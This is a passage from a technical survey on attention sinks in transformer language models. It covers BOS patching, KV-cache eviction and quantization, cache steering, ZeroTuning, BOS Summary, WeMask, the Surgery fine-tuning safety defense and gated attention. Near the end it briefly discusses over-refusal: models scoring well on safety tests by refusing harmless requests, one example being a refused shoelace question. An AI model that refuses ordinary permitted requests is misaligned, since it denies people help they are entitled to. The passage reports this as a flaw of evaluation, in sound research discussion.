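The patch can have an effect when the first tokens differ. In Llama or Qwen without BOS, two ordinary words at position 0 usually have nearly the same state in the middle layers. If their cosine similarity is 0.999, the patch rotates the state by only 2.6 degrees. Under the earlier assumptions about a head with 97% of its attention on the sink, this rotation still changes the output by about 4% of a normal value vector, slightly more than the ordinary tokens contribute. The difference should be larger in an earlier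 layer, where the massive activations do not yet dominate the part of the state that identifies the word.

Without BOS, Mistral's sink is the first full stop rather than the first word. Copying a middle-layer BOS state into position 0 would probably create a second sink, because the full stop would already have its massive activations by that layer. Any change in the answer could then come from the extra sink rather than from information about the first word.

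An experiment on GPT-2 gives direct evidence that moving part of a state can move the sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the positional signal that the first feed-forward block writes between the first two positions, and attention to the first position fell to 6% of its usual level. When they made the same swap in the block's output using GPT-2's raw position vectors, attention to the first position stayed at 99% of its usual level, so later layers respond to the block's transformed version of the signal.

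Patching BOS also has an effect if one run contains an edited BOS state, for instance after steering at every position. Copying the unedited state back right after the edit gives the same result as skipping position 0. One copy is enough if there are no later edits, because each later state at that position depends only on the one before it. If steering continues over several layers, the copy has to be repeated after each edit, or other tokens will attend to the altered state before it is restored.

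Changing the causal mask also removes the guarantee. *BOS Summary* (2026) lets BOS attend to the rest of the prompt when the model first processes it. The BOS state then depends on the prompt, so patching it can carry content from one prompt to another.

### Why an edit at position 0 reaches every token

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to the first token. An edit at the first token therefore changes a key and a value available to all later tokens in the next attention block, while an edit at the last token of a prompt affects no other prompt token.

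If each later token in a 100-token prompt gives the first token 80% of its attention in some head, the first token receives about 80 units of attention in total, and the other 99 receive an average of 0.2 each. Changing the value vector at position 0 therefore delivers about 400 times as much to the rest of the model as the same change at an average later position. For an edit to the residual stream in the middle of Llama-3.2-3B, normalization reduces that advantage about 14-fold, to a factor of nearly 30. A large patching effect at position 0 may therefore reflect the attention that position receives more than the importance of what the patch contains.

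Patching a head's output at one position avoids the problem, because it changes neither the sink's key and value nor any attention weights in that layer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this with two controls. One takes the outputs from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, to test whether the effect depends on the tokens. The other patches an equal number of random heads from outside the proposed circuit. If those include sink heads, the second control could show little effect simply because copying one near-zero output over another changes almost nothing. Choosing control heads whose output norms at the patched positions are similar to those of the circuit heads would make the comparison fairer.

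## Evicting, compressing and editing the key-value cache

A language model processes the prompt once and then adds one token at a time. To generate each one, it uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The causal mask keeps these from changing, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. In Llama 2 7B, every token adds a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each in all 32 layers, or 262,144 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the cache for a text of 4,096 tokens takes up 2.1 GB. Engineers save memory by deleting old entries or storing entries less precisely, and both can damage the sink.

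### Why a sliding window breaks the model

The simplest way to limit the cache is a sliding window that keeps only the most recent tokens. Once the window is full, the next token pushes out the oldest entry, which is position 0. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that perplexity shoots up at exactly this point. They ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with three versions of a 1,024-token cache:

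| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent tokens | 5,158 |
| First 4 tokens and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Deleting the first entry in the cache has the same effect as blocking attention to the sink. Heads that should add almost nothing to the residual stream write large vectors into it. The remaining tokens are unlikely to become sinks, because the model computed their keys and values as those of ordinary tokens.

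The model performs much better if it discards the cache at every step and processes the last 1,024 tokens afresh, but this is slow. The oldest token is then first in the input and can attend only to itself, so it can become a new sink. StreamingLLM, the method Xiao and colleagues propose, keeps the first four tokens permanently and slides the window over the rest. It nearly matches the perplexity of recomputation, generates each token up to 22.2 times as fast, and remains stable over 4 million tokens. When Llama 2 70B Chat answered a continuous stream of easy science questions, its accuracy was 91.4% with StreamingLLM and 0.1% with a plain window. The method doesn't lengthen the model's memory, since the model can no longer attend to text that has left the window.

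Models differ greatly in how much they suffer without the first token. The next table gives perplexity by the number of initial tokens kept, in a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama and 2,048 for the others:

| Model | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
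| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |

In these figures, only Llama 2 7B needs more than two initial tokens to recover fully, although Xiao and colleagues conclude that one or two are not enough. They suggest that models learn to use several sinks because training texts rarely start with the same token. That explanation should apply to the other three models too, but they recover fully with one token. Llama 2 7B has a second sink at the first full stop or newline, which would help to explain the difference if it fell among the first four tokens.

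Evicting the first token from the cache raised Falcon-7B's perplexity by only 48%, while zeroing its massive activations raised it at least tenfold. One possible reason is that a zeroed sink stays in the cache and can pass an ordinary value vector to every head that attends to it, whereas an evicted sink passes nothing.

### Why position mattered more than meaning

The model performed almost as well with four line breaks in place of the original tokens, so it did not depend on the words that opened the book. In some models a newline can become a sink by itself, which would make this test easy to pass. But in Llama 2 13B, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations only at the starting token, where nearly any vocabulary item develops them.

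The sink depends on the token having come first when the model computed its state. A head applies a position code to the token's key in a separate, later step, and StreamingLLM bases that code on the token's place in the cache instead of its place in the text. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is processing token 9, these eight tokens get positions 0 to 7. In models with rotary position embeddings, the software stores each key before its rotation and rotates it again at every step. Without the renumbering, the distance between the sink and the current token would grow until it exceeded any distance used in training. With renumbering and a 1,024-token cache, it never exceeds about 1,000.

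### How one large value spoils an 8-bit scale

Quantization stores numbers in few bits by rounding each one to a multiple of a fixed step. With 8 bits and a scale centered on zero, the usual rule is

step = largest absolute value / 127

stored value = step × round(value / step)

If a massive activation of 2,500 shares a scale with ordinary values, the step is 19.7, and every value smaller than 9.8 becomes zero:

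| Largest value on the scale | Step | 0.2 becomes | 0.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 19.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.394 |
| 1 | 0.0079 | 0.197 | 0.299 |

These sizes are realistic. In *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, Son, Park and colleagues (2024) measured a largest value of 2,461 and a median of 0.23 at the input to the last block of Llama 2 7B. Capping the scale at 1 would preserve the ordinary values but cut the massive activation to 1, which is nearly the same as zeroing it.

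The damage depends on which tokens share a scale. When Son and colleagues stored the weights and activations of Llama 2 7B in 8 bits, its perplexity rose from 5.47 to 9,250 if all tokens shared one scale fixed in advance, and to 8.01 if they shared one computed for each input. With a separate scale for every token, perplexity stayed at 5.47, because the sink then reduced the precision of only its own values.

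### Outliers from heads that have nothing to add

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, traced such outliers to attention heads that try to do nothing. Suppose such a head should leave a share ε of its attention for n other tokens with equal logits. The sink's logit must then exceed theirs by

ln(n (1 − ε) / ε)

which is 10.4 for 1,000 tokens and a share of 3%. Normalization limits the vectors from which the head computes its queries and keys. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore argue that the preceding feed-forward block has to write huge values to create such a gap. Since softmax never reaches exactly zero, training keeps pushing those values up.

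Their first evidence came from BERT, an older language model without a causal mask. More than 97% of its outliers coincided with delimiters such as full stops, commas and a separator token. A head linked to the strongest outliers gave nearly all its attention to these tokens, whose value vectors were small. BERT's first token can attend to later tokens, so the need for a sink does not seem to depend on a causal mask, though the mask helps determine where the sink forms.

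Bondarenko and colleagues then trained BERT with a modified softmax that can produce exact zeros. It replaces each attention weight a by 1.03a − 0.03 and sets negative results to zero, which removes every weight below about 3%. The largest activation fell from 735 to 20, and 8-bit perplexity fell from 1,294 to 4.55. A similar change that produced exact ones instead of zeros left the largest activation at 741. This is good evidence that outliers in BERT arise because ordinary softmax cannot produce exact zeros. But in OPT-125M, a small causal model, the softmax with exact zeros raised 8-bit perplexity from 21 to 37, and they have no explanation for this.

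Later work also weakens the claim that a head needs huge activations to create a sink. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested an extra normalization that shrank the largest activation but left nearly as many sink heads.

### Protecting the first token's cached entries

In a model with quantized weights, the BOS state is slightly wrong in every layer, and all later tokens attend to its wrong keys and values. *IntactKV* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) corrects these keys and values by computing them once with the original model and loading them into the quantized model's cache at full precision. They only need to be computed once because the state of a fixed BOS token is the same in every prompt.

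IntactKV is useful as an experiment because it changes nothing except the first token's cached entries. The table gives results for the first LLaMA 7B model with 3-bit weights, whose perplexity on web text was 7.36 before quantization. RTN simply rounds each weight to the nearest step, while the other methods try to reduce the resulting error:

| Quantization method | Perplexity | With exact BOS entries | Share of the increase removed |
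|---|---|---|---|
| RTN | 9.15 | 8.52 | 35% |
| GPTQ | 8.59 | 8.30 | 24% |
| AWQ | 8.26 | 8.12 | 16% |
| OmniQuant | 8.26 | 8.25 | 1% |

Plain rounding therefore does about a third of its damage through a single token. OmniQuant does almost none of its damage that way, so a quantized model doesn't necessarily have a badly distorted sink.

For chat models, Liu and colleagues kept the entries for the whole system prompt exact. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on Llama 2, the prompt is 34 tokens long and its entries take only 0.13% as much memory as the model's parameters. They also trained the stored entries to offset errors elsewhere in the model. Training the BOS entries alone worked about as well as leaving them exact. Training the entries for the full system prompt raised GPT-4's rating of a 3-bit Vicuna 13B from 5.34 to 5.44 out of 10, compared with 5.52 for the unquantized model.

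### Moving the sink into a fixed prefix

Another solution is to put permanent sinks in front of every input, so that none form in the text. CushionCache, a method from Son and colleagues, builds such a prefix one token at a time, each time picking the token that most reduces the rounding error at later positions. It stops when a new token no longer halves that error, then trains the prefix's keys and values directly. The text alone determines the quantization scale, so massive activations in the prefix no longer enlarge it.

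In Llama 2 7B, the prefix cut the largest value in the text from 2,461 to 26 and left the median almost unchanged. Perplexity with one fixed 8-bit scale fell from 9,250 to 5.98. With a separate scale for every token, perplexity fell to 5.37, below the unquantized model's 5.47, so the trained prefix must also help prediction in some way besides improving quantization. In a test on Llama 3 8B, however, the untrained prefix already achieved 91% of the accuracy gain.

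The search and training took six hours for Llama 2 7B. *PrefixQuant* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cut this to 12 seconds by choosing, for its prefix, the tokens at which outliers most often occur. In the output of that model's second block, two of 2,048 tokens accounted for 94.7% of the 4-bit quantization error. A common remedy is to rotate the states, which spreads large values over many channels. Rotation cut the largest input to one layer of that block from more than 1,500 to about 15, and the prefix cut it to 0.07.

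PrefixQuant keeps the prefix's keys and values in full precision. For Llama 3 8B, the prefix is one BOS token. Adding it lowered 4-bit perplexity from 11.70 to 7.53 with a scale for each token, and from 141 to 7.93 with fixed scales. The unquantized model's perplexity is 6.14. Some of the gain comes from choosing better scales once the largest values are excluded.

The prefix for Llama 2 7B is a full stop, a newline and BOS, in that order, so BOS is at index 2 and the prompt starts at index 3. Llama 2 13B also gets two other tokens before BOS, which suggests that it can have a second sink even though Mingjie Sun and colleagues found only one. The two studies use different criteria for outliers, and the outliers' locations vary with the text.

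The same approach has spread to image models. In *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025), quantization with one shared scale reduced DINOv2's accuracy from 83.3% to 19.2%. Giving the outlier tokens their own scales raised it to 76.6%.

### Finding every sink in a compressed cache

Quantizing the cache creates a different problem, because the sink's keys and values are unusually small. *KVSink* (Su and Yuan, 2025) found that in Llama 2 7B with fixed scales, leaving the sinks out of both calibration and quantization reduced the rounding error by up to 81% for keys and 68% for values.

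With a separate 4-bit scale for each token, the sinks' value vectors had a mean squared error of only 0.0001, compared with 0.0011 for other tokens. But if rounding errors are independent, each token contributes its squared attention weight times its mean squared error to the error in the head's output. In the example head, where the sink gets 96.9% of the attention and the other tokens get 1.8%, 0.7% and 0.7%, the sink would still cause more than 99% of the output error.

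Su and Yuan also found that what the sinks add to a head's output points in nearly the same direction at every token, and they interpret this as a bias. This part of their evidence is weak, because attention only scales a sink's value vector, so the direction can't vary when there is only one sink.

KVSink finds the tokens with the largest entries in a single massive channel, in the layer where massive activations first appear, and keeps their keys and values at 16 bits. KVQuant, a 2-bit method, already protects the first token. Adding KVSink to it, with five protected tokens, lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 13B from 16.26 to 5.10, compared with 4.57 without quantization. Some of this gain might come from protecting four more tokens, whichever they were. A fairer test used fixed 4-bit scales on Llama 2 70B and protected five tokens in both conditions. KVSink came within 2.5 points of the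 unquantized perplexity, while protecting the first five tokens left perplexity at 59.5.

KVSink searches for sinks only once, in one layer, while the model processes the prompt. It would miss a full stop that becomes Mistral's sink during generation, as well as the secondary sinks that appear in DeepSeek-14B after layer 22.

### When the cache and the experiment disagree

Researchers often study quantized models because they fit on cheaper hardware. The sink in a quantized model may differ from the original's. If the BOS token is fixed, one run of each model is enough to compare the BOS state, keys and values in every layer. If these differ noticeably, researchers have to repeat, on the quantized model, any comparison of steering with and without the sinks.

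In a model with CushionCache or PrefixQuant, the sink is in a cached prefix, not in the prompt. Searching the prompt for large norms should therefore find nothing, and skipping the prompt's first token does not protect the sink. Loading the same weights without the prefix would probably bring the massive activations back.

A plain 1,024-token sliding window evicts the attention sink once the text exceeds 1,024 tokens, so the model computes later activations without it. StreamingLLM avoids this by keeping the first four tokens in the cache, but once the window starts to move, the fifth cache entry holds a different token at each step. A script that uses a token's position in the text as its cache index will then edit the wrong token.

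Steering that starts partway through a text has different effects with and without a cache. Suppose a model processes a 100-token prompt without steering, and a script then starts adding a vector at every position the model processes. With a cache, the model processes only new tokens, so BOS and the rest of the prompt keep their unsteered keys and values. Without a cache, the model reprocesses the whole text at every step, so the script steers BOS and the rest of the prompt too. Reusing a system prompt's stored cache also leaves that prompt's keys and values unsteered. Whether the script steers BOS should matter mainly for rotation, which turns the sink's state much further than plain addition does.

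The opposite mistake is to turn steering off and keep the cache. Later tokens will still attend to steered keys and values, so a control run that reuses this cache is not a proper control.

### Steering through the cache

Some methods steer a model by editing the cache directly. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edit only the last token of the prompt. They compare prompts whose examples include worked reasoning with prompts whose examples give only answers, and average the differences between the keys and values at the last token. After the model has processed a new prompt, they edit that token's entries once in every layer:

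new key = key + c_k S_k

new value = value + c_v S_v

S_k and S_v are the average differences, and c_k and c_v set the strength. The method appends a neutral token, such as a newline, so that the edited entry is already in the cache when generation starts.

Cache steering raised accuracy in 20 of 24 combinations of six small models and four tests when the models always chose the most likely next token. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on hard science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on school mathematics. The first cache entry stayed unchanged throughout, so cache steering can work without editing the sink.

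The same edit would be far stronger at the first entry. The best value strength in one of their tests was about 6. If a head gives the last prompt token 1% of its attention, the edit adds 0.06 S_v to the head's output. At a sink with 97% of the attention, it would add 5.8 S_v, nearly a hundred times as much. Normalization shrinks an edit to the sink in the residual stream but not in the cache, because the model has already normalized the state it used to compute the entry.

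Belitsky and colleagues argue that cache edits do not build up across layers, because the model never recomputes the stored entries. This is true of the entries themselves, but each new token passes through all the edited layers in turn, so the effects can still build up in its residual stream.

*Knowledge Packs* (2026) steers a model by editing only the cached values. Editing the middle third of the layers (12 of 36 in one model) worked as well as editing all of them. Like Activation Addition, the method takes the difference between two caches, so a shared BOS token leaves the first entry unchanged.

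Joining caches can introduce extra sinks. *Knowledge Packs* compared ways of building the cache in Qwen3-8B on 200 questions that require combining facts. Accuracy was 84.0% when the model processed all the facts in one run, 84.5% when the cache was built in sequence with correct positions, and 78.0% when separately computed caches were joined with wrong positions. Each separately computed cache starts with an isolated token, which probably becomes a sink in Qwen, so extra sinks may have caused some of the loss, along with the wrong positions.

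Skipping the first entry leaves the sink's value vector unchanged, but editing all the other keys can still raise or lower the sink's share of attention, as with residual steering.

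## Using the first token as the place to intervene

A small change at the first position can affect the whole text. This is usually a reason to leave that position alone, but four recent methods use it to intervene without having to work out which words matter.

### Scaling the attention on the first token

Older methods for redirecting attention have to find the important words first, either by hand or by asking a language model. If they pick a misleading word, they amplify it. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroTuning*, avoid this search by changing only the attention on the first token. If a head gives that token a weight of a_0, they multiply the weight by a factor γ and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one:

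new a_0 = γ a_0 / D

new a_j = a_j / D, for every other token j

where D = 1 + (γ − 1) a_0. Adding ln γ to the first token's logit would have the same effect. The other tokens keep their proportions, and the change is largest where a_0 is large. Doubling the weight of a sink that holds 97% of the attention roughly halves every other weight, while doubling the weight of a token that holds 2% lowers the others by only 2%.

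If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's new output is its old output divided by D. The factor then changes the size of the output but not its direction:

| γ | Output of a head with 97% on the sink | Output of a head with 20% on the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.1× | 1.16× |
| 0.6 | 1.6× | 1.09× |
| 2 | 0.51× | 0.83× |
| 4 | 0.26× | 0.63× |

In Han and colleagues' formula, a γ above 1 shrinks the differences between the attention weights on the text and a γ below 1 enlarges them, but the ratios stay the same. A negative word in a film review therefore keeps its share of the head's output. This is weaker than what they argue, that a γ above 1 flattens attention over the text and so stops the model from fixating on one negative word, while a γ below 1 sharpens it. Attention among the words can still shift in later layers, because their queries depend on the output of the scaled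 heads.

Scaling the first token gave larger and more stable gains on three tasks than scaling the second, third, middle or last token. Sentiment classification improved when the scaling factor γ was above 1, while answering questions about a passage and solving logic puzzles improved when it was below 1.

The full method scales only some heads. For each head, it tests whether more attention to the first token raises or lowers accuracy on 500 labeled examples. It keeps the larger of the two groups, scales the top 40% of heads, and searches for the best γ. The method doesn't have to find important words, but it does have to search over heads and strengths for each task, which takes four to five minutes on one GPU for Llama 3.1 8B.

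The table gives average accuracy over seven classification and seven multiple-choice data sets:

| Model | Classification | With ZeroTuning | Multiple choice | With ZeroTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 59.6% | 71.4% | 58.8% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 55.1% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 67.7% | 71.9% | 60.1% | 62.2% |

In Llama, a competing method that uses a language model to find the key words reached 63.7% on classification and 60.2% on multiple choice. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, ZeroTuning raised accuracy from 69.6% to 82.4%, while a small fine-tuning run on the same 500 examples reached 81.2%.

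Much of ZeroTuning's gain probably comes from getting the model to answer in the required form. The unmodified model sometimes answered "neutral" when the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative". Putting one worked example in the prompt raised BoolQ accuracy to 80.4%, and ZeroTuning then added only two points. Across four tasks, its average gain was 6.4 points with no examples, 1.8 with one and 3.1 with two.

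ZeroTuning also corrected over 80% of the sentiment errors in which the model gave its answer a probability below one half, but almost none of its confident errors. Han and colleagues conclude that the method helps a model use what it has already learned but can't replace fine-tuning.

Fast attention software often doesn't expose the attention weights, so the method scales the first token's key or the queries instead. Scaling the key has a much larger effect because it multiplies the logit. In the example head with a sink logit of 5, halving the sink's attention weight before rescaling roughly doubles the other weights, while halving its key lowers the logit to 2.5 and makes the other weights nine times as large.

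### Letting BOS attend to the prompt

ZeroTuning never changes the first token's own state, so a fixed BOS token still contains no information about the prompt. *BOS Summary* adds that information by editing one row of the causal mask in a single layer, which lets BOS attend to every prompt token while the model processes the prompt. All other tokens and layers keep the normal mask. The keys and values of BOS in later layers then depend on the prompt, and the model uses them for the whole answer.

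The researchers checked whether the new state identifies its prompt by comparing it with the average state of the ordinary tokens in each of 500 inputs. The closest match was the right input in up to 68% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 97% for Qwen3-VL 8B, two models that accept images. Random guessing would be right in 0.2% of cases.

Attention to BOS fell in all five measured combinations of model and input type. The drop ranged from 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B to 52 in Qwen3-VL. The Gemma models with image input moved most of the freed attention to the image, while Qwen3-VL moved almost all of it to the question and instructions.

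The next table gives average scores on four tests per row. All three columns use a prompt that asks the model to think step by step. The middle column is the researchers' own run of ZeroTuning, with one factor for all heads:

| Model and input | Prompt alone | With ZeroTuning | With BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, images and text | 72.6 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, images and text | 77.3 | 74.8 | 78.6 |
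| Gemma 3 4B, images and text | 67.0 | 65.6 | 68.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, images and text | 72.7 | 71.5 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text | 56.2 | 56.8 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, text | 68.0 | 69.3 | 70.8 |

Llama had the largest gain, partly because its baseline was poor. Thinking step by step made the model worse at three of the four tests. Using the better of a direct and a step-by-step prompt for each test would give an average of 59.7, only about one point below BOS Summary.

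The size of the gain doesn't track the loss of attention to BOS. Llama gained most although its attention to BOS barely changed. This is possible because a small change in the sink's value vector can add as much to a head's output as all the ordinary tokens do. *BOS Summary* suggests that both the new content and the freed attention may help, but its experiments don't separate the two effects. Giving BOS the summary of a different prompt would separate them. If the scores stayed high, the gain would come from the weaker sink, not the summary.

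ZeroTuning did worse than the plain prompt in three of the four models with image input. This is surprising because the researchers could have chosen a factor of 1, which changes nothing. They chose the factor using a tenth of the data, so they may have chosen badly, or their version may differ from the original in some unknown way. One known difference is that it applies the same factor to all heads instead of selecting heads. In the original experiments on Llama, a uniform factor gave 64.6% on classification, compared with 71.4% with head selection. The run is therefore weak evidence against the full method, but it shows that a uniform factor can fail on new models and tasks.

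### Masking part of the first token's state

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also aim to reduce the first token's influence on attention. They argue that its nearly constant direction makes attention less responsive to the input. In each layer after the one where massive activations appear, their method, WeMask, finds the channels with the largest learned weights in the normalization before attention. It then sets the first token's values in those channels to zero in the input to the attention block, but leaves the values in the residual stream unchanged.

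The table gives average accuracy on five tests for a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B:

| Share of channels masked | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask also used in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| 10% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| 30% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| 50% | 64.7% | 64.8% |
| 70% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| 100% | 37.9% | 62.2% |

The gains are at most half a point. The last row helps reconcile this work with the finding that models collapse when researchers zero the massive activations. Masking every channel gives the first token a key of zero, and so a logit of zero. In the example head, the sink's weight would fall from 97% to 17%, and the head's output would become 27 times as large. The model breaks down if researchers apply the mask without training, but it recovers most of its accuracy if they train it with the mask.

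WeMask masks 70% of the channels, choosing those with large normalization weights, yet it raised accuracy on the science test ARC-C from 86.7% to 87.5%. It probably does no damage because it spares the massive channels, as it would if their normalization weights are small. Shi and colleagues describe WeMask as suppressing the dominant channels, but their own control suggests otherwise. When they masked the channels with the largest values instead, accuracy fell to 29.1%, almost the same as after masking everything. Random masks lowered it to 57.5%.

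Masking 70% of the ordinary channels in the invented state from the first section turns the vector by about 3 degrees, compared with 87 degrees for zeroing the two massive activations. The learned weights amplify the masked channels, so the change that reaches the attention block is larger than 3 degrees. This is consistent with the weaker but still visible sink in the study's attention maps.

The number of layers the mask covers also matters. Shi and colleagues applied it in only one layer for their mathematics and safety tests. Masking every channel in that layer changed accuracy from 20.3% to 20.9% on school mathematics and from 43.0% to 38.3% on harder problems. The massive activations were still in the residual stream, so the next layer could use them as usual.

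The benefit did not appear in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the mask after fine-tuning slightly lowered all five scores, and fine-tuning with the mask raised three and lowered two.

### Limiting harmful drift during fine-tuning

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data run the risk that a few harmful examples will undo its safety training. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, try to prevent this by controlling how strongly each head uses the sink. They first find the token that receives the most attention, which is usually the first but need not be. For each head h, they measure the average attention α_h that the other tokens give it, once on harmful requests with harmful answers and once on harmful requests with refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

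d_h = α_h(harmful answers) − α_h(refusals)

Fine-tuning then minimizes

usual loss + (λ / H) Σ_h max(0, d_h)

where H is the number of heads and λ sets the strength. The extra term penalizes any head that attends more to the sink on harmful answers than on refusals.

In tests with 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest school mathematics, the method reduced the share of unsafe answers to new harmful requests from 27.6% to 8.9% in Llama 3 8B. The best of six other defenses reduced it to 14.8%. Accuracy in mathematics was 68.5% with the method, compared with 64.7% without a defense. The share of unsafe answers also fell from 27.3% to 8.2% in Gemma 2 9B and from 27.3% to 11.3% in Qwen2.5 14B.

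The evidence that the sink itself is responsible is weaker. As the share of harmful training data rose from zero to a half, the number of heads with positive divergence rose only from 553 to 580, out of about 1,000. The paper is also inconsistent about the key ablation, since switching off these heads makes the model less harmful according to a figure caption but more harmful according to the text describing that figure.

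Guozhi Liu and colleagues ran a control that replaced attention to the sink with the norm of each head's activations. At its best setting, this version reduced unsafe answers to 9.4% in Llama and 11.6% in Gemma, nearly as low as the original, and Gemma did better at mathematics with it (81.0% compared with 77.1%). Most of the protection therefore seems to come from training heads to treat harmful answers and refusals differently, whichever measure is used, with the sink adding a modest improvement.

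### Confining an edit to one behavior

Changing the attention on the first token alters how much a head writes, while changing the first token's value vector adds the same vector, at varying strength, to every later token. Ordinary steering after the prompt also adds a fixed vector, but the user chooses a direction that represents a concept, which doesn't happen in any of these four methods. Even in BOS Summary, where the added vector depends on the prompt, the model's existing weights determine that vector.

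This makes side effects likely, and the runs in which Han and colleagues applied one fixed factor to all heads of Llama 3.1 8B show them clearly:

| Task | γ = 0.6 | Unchanged | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 53.8% | 73.2% | 86.2% |
| Question types (TREC) | 17.2% | 14.0% | 12.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0% | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 40.2% | 39.4% | 37.4% |

A factor that raises results by 13 points on sentiment lowers them by two points on logic. Selecting heads improves the result on the chosen task, but the selection, like the factor, is specific to that task.

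Han and colleagues argue that ZeroTuning changes the content of the model's predictions as well as its confidence. Changing the sampling temperature makes the model more or less confident without changing which token ranks first, and it brought no improvement in their tests. ZeroTuning can also work without labels. Choosing the γ that minimizes the model's average uncertainty gave 67.0% over five tasks, compared with 67.5% with labels and 59.0% without tuning. This choice still requires a batch of inputs from the task.

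For BOS Summary, the best layer also varies by model and task, but accuracy was nearly flat across much of the network, so a poor choice should reduce accuracy only slightly. Surgery is more sensitive to its settings. Raising λ from 300 to 500 in Qwen2.5 14B doubled the share of unsafe answers to 22.2%, and a learning rate ten times lower cut Llama's accuracy in mathematics to 19.4%, compared with 47.7% for undefended training at the same rate.

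Safety edits also need to be tested on harmless requests, since a model can score well on safety tests by refusing too much. When Shi and colleagues masked 70% of channels, their model's score on XSTest, which penalizes needless refusals, rose from 66.2% to 74.0%, and the model became no less safe on a test of harmful requests. The Surgery experiments measure unsafe answers and task accuracy but not needless refusals, and one of their two examples of a successful rejection is a request for how to tie someone's shoelaces together unnoticed.

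## Models whose attention has been redesigned

Many open-weight models released in late 2026 no longer use plain softmax attention throughout. Some have gates on their attention heads or a learned sink term, and others replace most attention layers with recurrent ones. These changes can remove the attention sink, the massive activations, both or neither, so the right precautions depend on which of the two remain.

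### What each change removes

The cleanest comparison comes from the 7-billion-parameter models that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens:

| Design | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
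| Gate for each channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Gate for each head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| One gate per token, shared by all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Gate for each head that ignores the text | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Gate that depends only on the position | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |

Extra normalization shrinks the massive activations but leaves the sink in place, so the search for sinks has to rely on attention scores. A search for values above 100 would find nothing in the model whose peak is 92, although 42% of its heads have a sink. Smaller activations also make the direction of the first token's state easier to change. If a single value of 3,818 supplies nearly all the length of that state, adding a perpendicular vector of length 20 turns it by 0.3 degrees. With a value of 92, the same vector turns it by 12 degrees. Plain addition usually leaves the sink intact in an ordinary Llama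 model but might damage it in a model with extra normalization, so position 0 still needs an exemption.

The variant with a peak of 92 uses a method of handling queries and keys taken from the OLMo models. That fits the earlier zeroing tests, in which OLMo-2-7B was the only model without massive activations.

A model can also have huge activations but few sinks, so huge activations alone don't show that a model has strong sinks. In the model that Sun and colleagues scored only on predictions at least 1,024 tokens into the text, sinks were rare, but the largest activation was 38,470.

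### Gates on the output of a head

A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form for one head:

gate = σ(x · w)

new output = gate × old output

Here x is the current token's normalized state, w is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid function. The softmax is unchanged, so the attention weights still sum to one. But a head whose gate is near zero adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to, so it no longer needs a sink.

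Gates had the same effect in a 15-billion-parameter model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that, in the original experiments in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gates cut average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation from 1,053 to 94. A gate shared by all heads left 30.1% of attention on the first token. This makes sense if different heads need to be turned off at different tokens, which a shared gate can't do.

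A gate removes the sink only if it learns to close during training. *Do New Attention Mechanisms* tested this in models of about a million parameters. Adding gates cut the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, but attention to the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%. That drop is small compared with the variation between runs, since attention to the first token ranged from 9% to 46% across three runs of the ungated model. The gates stayed mostly open, averaging 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model. *Gated Attention* likewise found that sinks and massive activations grew when the gates were less sparse.

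The first token needs much less protection where the gates do close. If a head gives the first token 4.8% of its attention, blocking that attention raises the other weights by only 5%. Evicting the token from the cache should also do little harm, though I know of no test of this in a gated model.

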